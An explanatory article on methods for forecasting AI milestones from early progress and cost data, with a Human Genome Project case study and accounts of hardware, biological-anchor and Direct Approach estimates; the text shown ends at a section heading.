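# Forecasting when AI milestones will arrive from early progress and cost data

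## What a forecast from early data needs

Technology forecasting estimates when a technique, a product or a scientific programme will reach a stated goal. One branch uses early records of how much a programme has achieved and what each unit of achievement has cost. Forecasters have applied it to aircraft, computer chips and solar panels, and now to artificial intelligence (AI). *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the methods, sorts the common growth curves into exponential growth, the S-shaped curve and the experience curve, which relates cost to the amount produced.

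A milestone is the achievement whose date a forecaster wants to predict. The forecaster needs a measure, a number that rises or falls as the work progresses, such as the number of DNA bases read, the price of a kilowatt-hour, or the share of test questions answered correctly. The forecaster also needs a finish line, which is the value at which the milestone counts as reached, and a rate of change, which comes from the past record. Because the record stops at the present, the forecaster also needs a reason to expect that rate to continue.

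### The doubling formula

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the present level is $P$ and the doubling time is $d$, the level after a time $t$ is $P \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Setting this equal to the finish line $F$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{remaining time} = d \times \log_2(F/P)$$

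The logarithm to base 2 simply counts the doublings between here and the finish line.

Exponential progress can look negligible until shortly before a goal is reached. Suppose a project is 1% complete after seven years, and the completed share doubles every year. Going from 1% to 100% is a factor of 100, or 6.64 doublings, so the project will finish in another 6.6 years if the doubling continues. A straight-line forecast would assume one-seventh of a percentage point per year and predict 693 years for the remaining 99 points. With continued doubling, more than half the project's total time has already passed at 1%, and the project will still be only half finished one year before the end.

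A forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the distance left to the milestone. The remaining time is proportional to the doubling time, so if the share doubles every 15 months rather than every 12, the forecast grows by 1.7 years, from 6.6 to 8.3. It depends only on the logarithm of the distance, so a milestone ten times further off adds 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years at the original pace. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the distance and still get a usable date. The effect of an error in the doubling time also grows with the distance. For a gap of 10,000 times, the same three-month error adds 3.3 years instead of 1.7.

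Both kinds of error appear in forecasts by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR estimates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months and noted that a tenfold error in the measurements would shift the forecast dates by only about two years (3.3 doublings of seven months each). Fitting the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years, so the choice of years mattered more than a tenfold measurement error would. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days from 2023 on. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in time horizon would take 3.6 years and 2.4 years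 respectively.

Doubling times also change over time. The number of components on a computer chip, the original subject of Moore's law, doubled every year at first, then every 18 months and later every two years, as *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts.

### Log scales, S-curves and log-odds

On a log scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1 to 10 takes up as much space as 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and its slope gives the doubling time. The invented project's first seven years lie flat along the bottom of an ordinary axis, but on a log scale they are as informative as later years. However, equal multiplications are not necessarily equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much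 easier for AI systems than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and a completed share cannot pass 100%. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The standard version is the logistic curve, which obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $y$ is the level, $k$ the initial growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. While $y$ is small compared with $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is that of an exponential. Only later does the bracket shrink and growth slow down. Here is the invented project under three assumptions, all starting from 1%:

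| Years from now | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 4% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 16% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 64% | 39.3% |
| 8 | 2.1% | complete | 72.1% |
| 10 | 2.4% | complete | 91.2% |

After two years, the exponential and the S-curve differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which any real measurement error would hide. But by the exponential's completion date, the project is only half done on the S-curve, where it reaches 99% 13.3 years after the start.

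*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is so hard to avoid. Early data carry a lot of information about $k$ but very little about $L$ or the turning point, where growth begins to slow. In one of the paper's examples, nothing slows growth until the level reaches half the ceiling, so no amount of early data, even perfectly measured, can reveal the ceiling.

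They observe that, in practice, fitted S-curves tend to place the turning point close to the date of the forecast, whenever the forecast is made. Their main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise.

The same dispute has arisen in AI. On its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects the S-curve for its data, partly because tiny differences in the early points produce very different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and got a turning point in June 2025, five months before the release of the newest system in their data. They acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an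 S-curve. No slowdown had appeared by October 2026, when an updated article by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, put the doubling time at four months.

An S-curve is easier to extrapolate when its ceiling is known. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line when scores are converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A forecaster can then extend the line, as with an exponential on a log scale. The conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, adds 0.70 (in natural logarithms), while going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. This method works for test scores, but not for a quantity such as the length of task a system can complete, because nobody knows whether that has a ceiling.

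### Two laws of falling cost

Forecasters who start from cost use one of two rules. Moore's law in its general form says that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from his work on aircraft, says that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. Many writers call Wright's law the experience curve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) instead uses "experience curve" for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the claim that the plot has the shape Wright proposed.

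The doubling formula also works for a price that follows Moore's law. The remaining time is the price's halving time multiplied by log2 of the ratio of the present price to the target price. If the price falls 30% a year, it halves every 1.9 years, and a product that costs 100 times its target price will reach that target in about 13 years.

Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, so using it to forecast a date also requires a forecast of production, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A hundredfold fall in cost then takes 20.6 doublings, which means cumulative production must grow to about 1.6 million times its current level. That would take about 21 years if cumulative production doubles every year, or about 41 years if it doubles every two years.

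Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* why Wright's law and Moore's law are so hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is also a constant percentage fall per year, so both laws predict the same costs. Their forecasts differ when production speeds up or stalls. If production stops, costs stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's law.

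### What forecasters measure in AI

AI progress is usually measured with benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems score close to the maximum and the differences between their scores are no larger than statistical noise. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems meant to stay too hard for AI systems, was saturated just over a year after its release, according to 80,000 Hours. A forecaster's data therefore often ends before the milestone arrives. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale that covers a wider range of ability.

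The scores depend on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. 80,000 Hours reports that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold every two years. Together, these trends are equivalent to increasing compute roughly twelvefold each year.

Benchmark scores rise fairly regularly with training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, modelled the best scores on six benchmarks as an S-curve in the logarithm of training compute. Curves fitted to older models also fit newer ones on four of the six, but in mathematics the scores attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. Because compute grows exponentially over time, its logarithm rises at a steady rate, so an S-curve in log compute is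 also an S-curve in time.

The link between AI progress and inputs such as compute is the most concrete reason to expect a rate of progress to last, but it is also a reason to expect that rate to fall once the inputs grow more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties growth in time horizons to growth in compute, and its forecasts hold only if the relation seen between 2018 and 2025 continues. 80,000 Hours expects the inputs to keep growing until at least 2028 and to hit bottlenecks around 2030.

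Inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task, is a separate quantity. Systems often do better when they use more computation on each problem, so the first success at a task may cost more than most users would pay.

### Three kinds of milestone

How much of this applies depends on the kind of milestone. When sequencing a genome, workers can count the total units and already know how to do each one, so "1% complete" has a clear meaning, though the remaining units may turn out harder than the early ones.

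Other milestones are reached when an existing product becomes cheap enough. How cheap it must be depends on the prices of the alternatives, which can also change. For solar electricity, Nagy and colleagues compared their projections with coal power at roughly 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

An ability that nobody has yet built is much harder to forecast, because there is no list of parts to complete. If present systems score zero, the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no date. The forecaster has to use a proxy for the ability, and people can disagree about what score on the proxy would count as reaching it. For example, it is unclear what a time horizon of three years would mean for an AI system. METR (2026) notes that most human projects of even a few months involve working with other people, but its own test tasks are all self-contained.

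Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation suits tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level but fails for tasks they cannot do at all. His evidence includes a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omitted programming, mathematics and question answering. For abilities that AI lacks, he would start from how much computation and data the human brain needs. Ray Kurzweil did something similar in 1999, when he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law to forecast human-level AI in 2029.

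Most AI milestones are abilities of this sort, and their effects can come later than the date forecast for the ability itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it measurably changes society. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.

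### Four views of early data

Some forecasters think technologies normally progress by steady doubling, so a programme that is 1% of the way to its goal may be close to reaching it. Others would date a milestone by the falling cost of reaching it. Sceptics of both methods reply that early progress comes from the easy parts and that the last part takes longest. Still others think AI will speed up its own progress, so that doubling times shrink and even an exponential forecast is too late.

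Forecasters disagree about whether the rate of growth holds steady, falls or rises as a milestone gets closer, and whether scores near zero hide steady gains. They also disagree about how far a cost trend can be trusted, and whether a system that reaches the milestone on a test can do the real work the test stands for.

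## The case for steady doubling: the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to determine the order of the roughly 3 billion DNA bases, or chemical letters, in the human genome. It began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule and finished in 13. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who forecasts technology from exponential trends, uses it to argue that a project can be on schedule even when very little of the work seems to be done.

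O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, quotes a short version of the argument, in which only 1% of the genome was done after seven years and critics said the project could not succeed, but the work was only seven yearly doublings from completion. Kurzweil (2007) gives a longer version that starts in 1989, when scientists had collected a ten-thousandth of the genome and mainstream researchers doubted that anyone could do the rest in 15 years. Halfway through, sceptics took the 1% as proof that they had been right. Kurzweil adds that measures of this kind double every 11 to 13 months and grow smoothly, with "no discontinuities".

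Both versions date from four years after the project ended, when anyone could pick a doubling time that gave the right end date. A fairer test uses only what people could have known beforehand.

### The record of finished sequence

JASON (1997), a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the project near its halfway point. In late 1997 public databases held about 80 million bases of human sequence, or 2.7% of the genome, and laboratories had added half of that in the previous six months. The sequenced share had therefore passed 1% by the spring of 1997. Kurzweil's figure of 1% for the halfway point is too low by a factor of almost three, but that is only 1.4 doublings, or less than a year and a half on his schedule.

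The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) and the Department of Energy (DOE) jointly ran the American part of the project. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) gives a total of 180 million bases by September 1998, and its *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* gives 260 million for early 1999. Wixon's *Meeting Highlights* (2001) reports 1.75 billion for October 2001. An independent tally, Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, gives 2.85 billion for May 2004. The table uses that count for the project's completion a year earlier.

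| Date | Finished human sequence (million bases) | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 40 | |
| November 1997 | 80 | 6 months |
| October 1998 | 180 | 9 months |
| March 1999 | 260 | 9 months |
| October 2001 | 1,750 | 11 months |
| April 2003 | about 2,850 | 26 months |

The counts do not all follow the same rules (JASON's covers only stretches longer than 10,000 bases), so the doubling times are approximate. From November 1997 to April 2003 they average 12.6 months, within Kurzweil's range, but the growth was much less smooth than he suggests. Some slowing at the end is unavoidable as a share approaches 100%. The quick doublings at the start came when large-scale human sequencing was new and the total was so small that any serious effort would have doubled it.

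In late 1997, the doubling argument would have predicted the project's completion date well. The share of the genome sequenced had grown from a ten-thousandth in 1989 to 2.7%, which is 8.1 doublings, or one every 12 to 13 months. Extending that rate would have predicted completion in the spring of 2003, and the project announced completion that April. Matching the exact season is luck, since the 1989 share is a round number, but if the true share in 1989 was twice as large, the forecast moves only to early 2004.

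JASON was less confident at the time. It calculated that sequencing capacity would have to double every 18 months for seven years to meet the 2005 deadline, and reported that most observers thought this would require significant advances in technology.

### Forecasts from October 1998

By October 1998 the project was eight years old and about 6% of the sequence was finished. Laboratories could finish about 90 million bases a year, at about $0.50 a base. The project's leaders then published a new plan, with a capacity of 500 million bases a year at no more than $0.25 each, and completion by the end of 2003. A forecaster could have used these figures in several ways:

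| Assumption | Calculation | Years left | Forecast completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pace since 1990 continues | 94% ÷ 0.75% a year | 125 | 2124 |
| Capacity stays at its 1998 level | 2,820 million ÷ 90 million a year | 31 | 2030 |
| Capacity rises at once to the planned level | 2,820 million ÷ 500 million a year | 5.6 | 2004 |
| Finished share doubles every year | log2(100 ÷ 6) = 4.1 doublings | 4.1 | late 2002 |
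| What happened | about four doublings | 4.5 | April 2003 |

The average pace gives an absurd date because it includes years when hardly anyone was sequencing human DNA on a large scale. Current capacity gives a better estimate, but it is still off by 27 years because it leaves out later growth.

Forecasts based on planned capacity and on annual doubling both come within about a year of the true date. This weakens the case that doubling offers special insight, because the project's leaders did about as well without fitting a curve. They knew which machines were coming and how much money they could ask for. Their capacity target was too low for their own deadline, because finishing by the end of 2003 required an average of about 540 million bases a year.

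The forecast also depended on the choice of doubling time. A forecaster who used only the most recent year of data would have found a doubling time of about nine months and predicted completion around the end of 2001, 16 months too early.

### Why output kept doubling

The low early share was partly deliberate, which Kurzweil's account leaves out. The project's first five-year plan, for 1991 to 1995, was mainly to map the genome, because researchers needed maps to put sequenced fragments in the right place. In September 1998, NHGRI wrote that production sequencing of human DNA had begun "only recently". *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data sharing, describes a 1995 policy under which pilot groups were to complete about 3% of the genome before NHGRI's predecessor expanded the work to more laboratories. The 2.7% that JASON found in late 1997 was therefore close to the share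 at which the funders had planned to expand.

Some scientists had practical reasons to expect the project to finish on time. In *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence*, the Sanger Centre and the Washington University Genome Sequencing Center (1998) recall proposing in 1995 that existing technology could sequence the whole genome by 2005. They expected economies of scale, automation and gradual technical improvement to cut costs enough. By 1998 their laboratories had doubled the number of samples each machine could process in a run, from 48 to 96. Robots picked the DNA samples, and software had taken over much of the work of reading the machines' output and deciding which gaps to close next.

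Costs fell faster than some of the project's planners expected. DOE planners set goals of $0.50 a base for 1999 and $0.20 for 2003. The pilot laboratories had reached $0.20 to $0.30 by early 1999, and by November 2002 the cost was under $0.09, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). By then, capacity had passed 1.4 billion bases a year, almost three times the goal.

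Sequencing capacity grew nearly 16-fold between October 1998 and November 2002, through both cheaper sequencing and higher spending. The cost per base fell by a factor of about 5.6. Running at full capacity would have cost about $45 million a year at the start and about $126 million at the end, a 2.8-fold rise. On a log scale, cheaper sequencing accounts for a little over 60% of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

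Much of that money came after a competitor challenged the project. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced a private venture, soon to be called Celera, that would produce a version of the genome four years before the public project's deadline. Leaders of the public project responded by planning their own "working draft" by the end of 2001, as The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reports. A few months later they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. NHGRI awarded $81.6 million in new grants, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next 12 months. Bob Waterston, who directed the Washington University centre, later attributed the acceleration to better machines and Celera's announcement, according to Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*.

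Nobody could have predicted Celera's arrival from the sequencing record up to 1997. Kurzweil's answer is that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but their combined effect is regular, so something else would have kept the trend going if Celera had not appeared. The genome record is not enough to test this claim, because there was only one Human Genome Project. The Sanger and Washington University groups had aimed for 2005 before Celera existed, so a reasonable guess is that the rivalry and the extra money saved about two years. That would make the underlying trend somewhat slower than the one Kurzweil describes, though still far faster than linear progress.

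### Three dates for one genome

The project's success also depended on what counted as finished. Its leaders and Celera jointly announced drafts in June 2000. The public draft covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome but had about 150,000 gaps. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* quotes a complaint that the point chosen for announcing "completion" was "wholly arbitrary".

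The April 2003 version covered 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps. NHGRI (1998) had defined "finished" narrowly, as the DNA that laboratories could copy in bacteria and sequence with current technology. It had warned that this might leave out the centromeres, the highly repetitive regions where the two copies of a chromosome join. Strategic Genomics put the finished share at 92.3% of the genome's estimated length. That estimate of length was slightly too high, which explains part of the shortfall. The rest was DNA that the project had placed outside its scope. Powledge wrote at the time, in *Human genome project complete*, that the sequence was not fully complete and might never be.

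Researchers did not publish a gapless human genome until 2022. Going from 92% to 100% is about an eighth of a doubling. At one doubling a year, the remaining work should have taken about six weeks, but it took 19 years.

The reason lies in how laboratories assemble a genome, a process *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares to a jigsaw puzzle. No machine can read a chromosome from end to end, so software joins short pieces where the end of one matches the beginning of another. In a long repetitive stretch, many pieces look the same and fit in many places, so producing more of them does not help. NHGRI acknowledged in 2003 that closing the last gaps would need new technologies and individual research projects. More than a decade later, *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* still described the repetitive regions as the most challenging part of the field.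 Researchers solved the problem with machines that read much longer stretches at a time.

The work on the genome looks uniform because the project's definition of "finished" left out the hardest DNA. The blog post *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) gives a common defence of the genome as an example, calling it the perfect case for Kurzweil because the last 10% was as difficult as the first 10%. That is wrong for the genome as a whole but roughly true of the part the project set out to finish. Even in that part, closing gaps and correcting errors was slower than producing the draft. NHGRI estimates that the draft took 15 months and $300 million, and that turning it into the 2003 version took almost three more years and another $150 million.

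So a forecaster asked in 1998 when scientists would sequence the human genome could have correctly answered 2000, 2003 or 2022, depending on what counted as finished. The gap between those dates is far larger than the error from using a slightly wrong doubling time.

### The cost of a genome after 2003

Sequencing kept getting cheaper after the project ended, but at a very uneven rate. Since 2001, NHGRI has tracked the cost at the centres it funds. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* uses this series to put the cost per genome at just over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. The blog post *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing* quotes a New York Times article that gives two figures from between those years.

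| Date | Cost per genome | Halving time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | |
| July 2007 | $8.9 million | about 21 months |
| July 2011 | $10,500 | about 5 months |
| 2022 | $525 | about 30 months |

Until 2007 the cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than Moore's law for computer chips. NHGRI describes a "sudden and profound out-pacing of Moore's Law beginning in January 2008", when the centres replaced the method they had used since the Human Genome Project with a new generation of machines. Kurzweil's remark that exponential growth has no discontinuities appeared in the last quarter of 2007, just before the cost began to fall much faster.

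Forecasters could not have predicted the change from the earlier trend. Extending that trend from July 2007 gives a cost of about $1.8 million for July 2011, more than 170 times the actual $10,500, which the trend would not have reached until 2024. The later trend would have misled forecasters just as badly in the other direction. If the cost had kept halving every five months after 2011, sequencing a genome would have cost less than a dollar by early 2017, but in late 2015 it still cost a little under $1,500.

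When the Human Genome Project ended, NHGRI called for technology that could sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000. It estimated that a second reference genome would have cost about $50 million at the time, so the cost had to halve about 15.6 times to reach the target. At the 2001–2007 rate of decline, that would have taken until about 2030, but the cost was already well below $1,000 by 2022. A forecast based on that rate would therefore have been at least eight years too late, whereas sceptics usually warn that such forecasts are too early.

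Part of the fall in cost reflects a change in the product. Since 2008, NHGRI's figures have assumed that laboratories compare each new genome with the existing reference, which is much easier than assembling one from nothing. Most of the resulting sequences are also drafts. In 2006 a draft cost about $14 million, while NHGRI put a finished sequence at $20–25 million. Commercial prices are hard to compare because companies do not all count the same expenses. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced a "$60 genome", but that price should not be plotted on the same curve as NHGRI's costs.

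### Why the early data were informative

Researchers knew the size of the job almost from the start, and each base in the part of the genome that counted toward the goal took about as much work as the one before. Steady progress also required a working method, which laboratories had by the mid-1990s. They mainly needed to make it cheaper and run more of it. The work divided easily among many machines and centres, so extra money increased output within months.

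The price was also already close to what funders could pay. JASON calculated in 1997 that American funding at its current level would total about $2.5 billion over eight years. If all of it went to production sequencing, a cost of roughly $1 a base would be enough, and the best laboratories were already at $0.50. Only a fraction of the budget was available for sequencing, so costs still had to fall, but by a few times rather than thousands of times. A cost record is much more useful when the target is that near, because the forecast does not depend on a trend lasting for decades.

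These conditions are hard to meet for AI, where Kurzweil wanted to apply the lesson. O'Keefe reports that in 2007 Kurzweil thought humanity was near the same 1% point in its technological growth, and that he expected computers to surpass human intelligence by 2027. There is no total to divide by, so that 1% is a judgement about how far along the work is. The date may still turn out to be right, but the genome project's success is weak evidence for it. Kurzweil mainly counted the amount of computing that a dollar buys, rather than the share of the work completed.

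## The case for dating milestones by falling cost

Most AI milestones have no total against which to measure progress, so nobody can measure what share of the work remains. Some forecasters instead ask when developers will be able to afford the computation that an ability needs. They regard cost curves as a better guide to timing than present performance, because a system can score zero on a task for years while the computation needed for it gets steadily cheaper. A forecaster who knew both the price of computation and the amount required could date the first success without any performance scores.

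### The affordability rule

Let $p$ be the price of a unit of compute, $C$ the amount of compute required, and $S$ the most that anyone will spend. The milestone comes when

$$p \times C \le S$$

All three change over time. Better hardware lowers $p$, better algorithms lower $C$, and developers may raise $S$. Suppose that each year a dollar buys $h$ times as much compute, the same result takes $a$ times less compute, and budgets grow by a factor of $s$. If the cost is now $G$ times the budget, then

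$$\text{remaining time} = \frac{\log G}{\log (h \times a \times s)}$$

This is the doubling formula again, with three rates multiplied into one. In an invented example, an ability would cost a million times what anyone will pay today. Each year, hardware improves 1.4-fold, algorithms improve 3-fold, and spending grows 2.5-fold.

| Assumption | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| All three trends continue (10.5-fold a year) | 5.9 |
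| Spending stops growing now (4.2-fold a year) | 9.6 |
| Spending grows for three more years, then stops | 7.7 |
| Only hardware improves (1.4-fold a year) | 41 |
| All three continue, but the ability needs ten times more compute | 6.9 |
| All three continue, but algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year | 9.1 |

A tenfold error in the requirement costs one year here, while a wrong guess about algorithms costs more than three.

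### Brain-equivalent hardware

The earliest forecasts of this kind used hardware alone. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about $10^{13}$ calculations a second, by comparing the retina with image-processing programs and scaling the result up to the whole brain. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Erdil notes that Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 used a figure of about $10^{16}$. This thousandfold difference shifts the forecast date by about 20 years if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and nothing else changes.

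Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. His estimate covered the computation needed to run a brain-like program, but not to produce one. Modern AI is produced by training, which takes far more computation than a few seconds of use.

### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive from the cost of training it. TAI means AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that compute.

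For the first part, she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate the computation that went into making one. She measured it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. She estimated that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second and assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much.

Two of her six anchors are direct counts. A brain running for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the animals alive at a typical moment in evolution performed a total of $10^{25}$ FLOP a second, or $10^{41}$ FLOP over the $10^{16}$ seconds since the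 first neurons.

The other four anchors build the total from parts:

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times n$$

$F$ is the compute needed to process one second's worth of human experience. $H$ is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. $n$ is the number of training examples, which grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). The table gives each anchor's median and the probability Cotra assigned to that anchor. Some of the medians come from *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide to Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

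| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network on the brain's scale, with a horizon of seconds to minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network on the brain's scale, with a horizon of hours to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
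| Long horizon | Network on the brain's scale, with a horizon of weeks to years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra also lowered the probability of any requirement below $10^{27}$ FLOP, because companies could nearly afford such a training run already and would probably have paid for it if it produced transformative AI.

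The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought a system trained on short stretches of experience could handle customer calls or help write code. But a transformative system might have to learn new skills over months, as people do, and training that ability directly would mean waiting months for each piece of feedback. However, many long tasks break down into short ones. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) gives the example of a system that learns to write a good next sentence and can then write a whole essay by repeating the step.

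For the second part, Cotra projected the three trends in the affordability rule. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Karnofsky put the cost of training a brain-sized system on the hardest tasks at roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, so the forecast depended heavily on these trends.

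The result was an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In a post excerpted on the page *Ajeya Cotra*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes part of the change to a successor model by Tom Davidson, which also simulates how AI might speed up its own development.

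### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI published a different way of estimating the requirement in 2023, the Direct Approach, which starts from the measured behaviour of language models. These models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their average error $L$ falls in a regular way as developers add parameters ($N$) and training tokens ($D$):

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

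$E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The excess, $L - E$, measures how far the model's text departs from human text. As the excess shrinks, a judge has to read more before telling the two apart. Epoch AI assumed that a model would be transformative if a judge could not distinguish its scientific papers from an expert's. A forecaster can therefore pick a length of text, work out how small the excess must be, and solve the equation for the compute needed.

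For example, a typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge, so if a human needs the whole paper, the ideal judge needs about 106 tokens. If "telling apart" means reaching odds of ten to one, the excess error must fall to about 0.02 per token (in natural-log units). With Epoch AI's central values for the equation, that takes around $10^{30}$ FLOP.

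Small changes in the inputs have enormous effects on this estimate, even though it looks more solid than counting nematode neurons. Compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the text length, so text ten times longer needs about 3 million times as much. The factor for human judges, which Epoch AI calls perhaps its most subjective input, ranges from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. Moving between those values changes the compute requirement by nearly ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

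Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text, and so it shifted its estimates downward. With its default trends, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI presented these figures as what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

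### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil gives the clearest argument for reasoning from resources, an approach he recommends for tasks that AI systems cannot yet do at all. He argues that forecasters who extrapolate instead tend to imagine a slightly better version of what AI already does.

Erdil cites a 2012 exercise by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. At the rate they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away. In their 2013 study of automation, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, just as deep learning was removing that limit. Erdil finds the same habit in Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks that existing systems could affect, so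 it left out any that later systems might learn.

Erdil's alternative starts from the compute and data known to be enough for a human brain. A brain runs on about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second and uses about $10^{24}$ FLOP to learn everything it knows by the age of 30. By 2025, developers could match both figures, and on most tasks they also had as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they still lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using less than $10^{45}$ FLOP, and developers had used at most about $10^{30}$. Erdil assumed that the search was equally likely to succeed in each of the 15 tenfold steps between those numbers. He expected cumulative compute to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three steps and gives a 20% chance of success. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true chance was higher because developers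 can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks a score of zero means an ability is far away, but it is much weaker for predicting when abilities will arrive. The 20% comes from spreading the probability evenly over the 15 steps, and the brain's use of resources gives no reason to spread it that way.

### Whether cheap compute supplies the method

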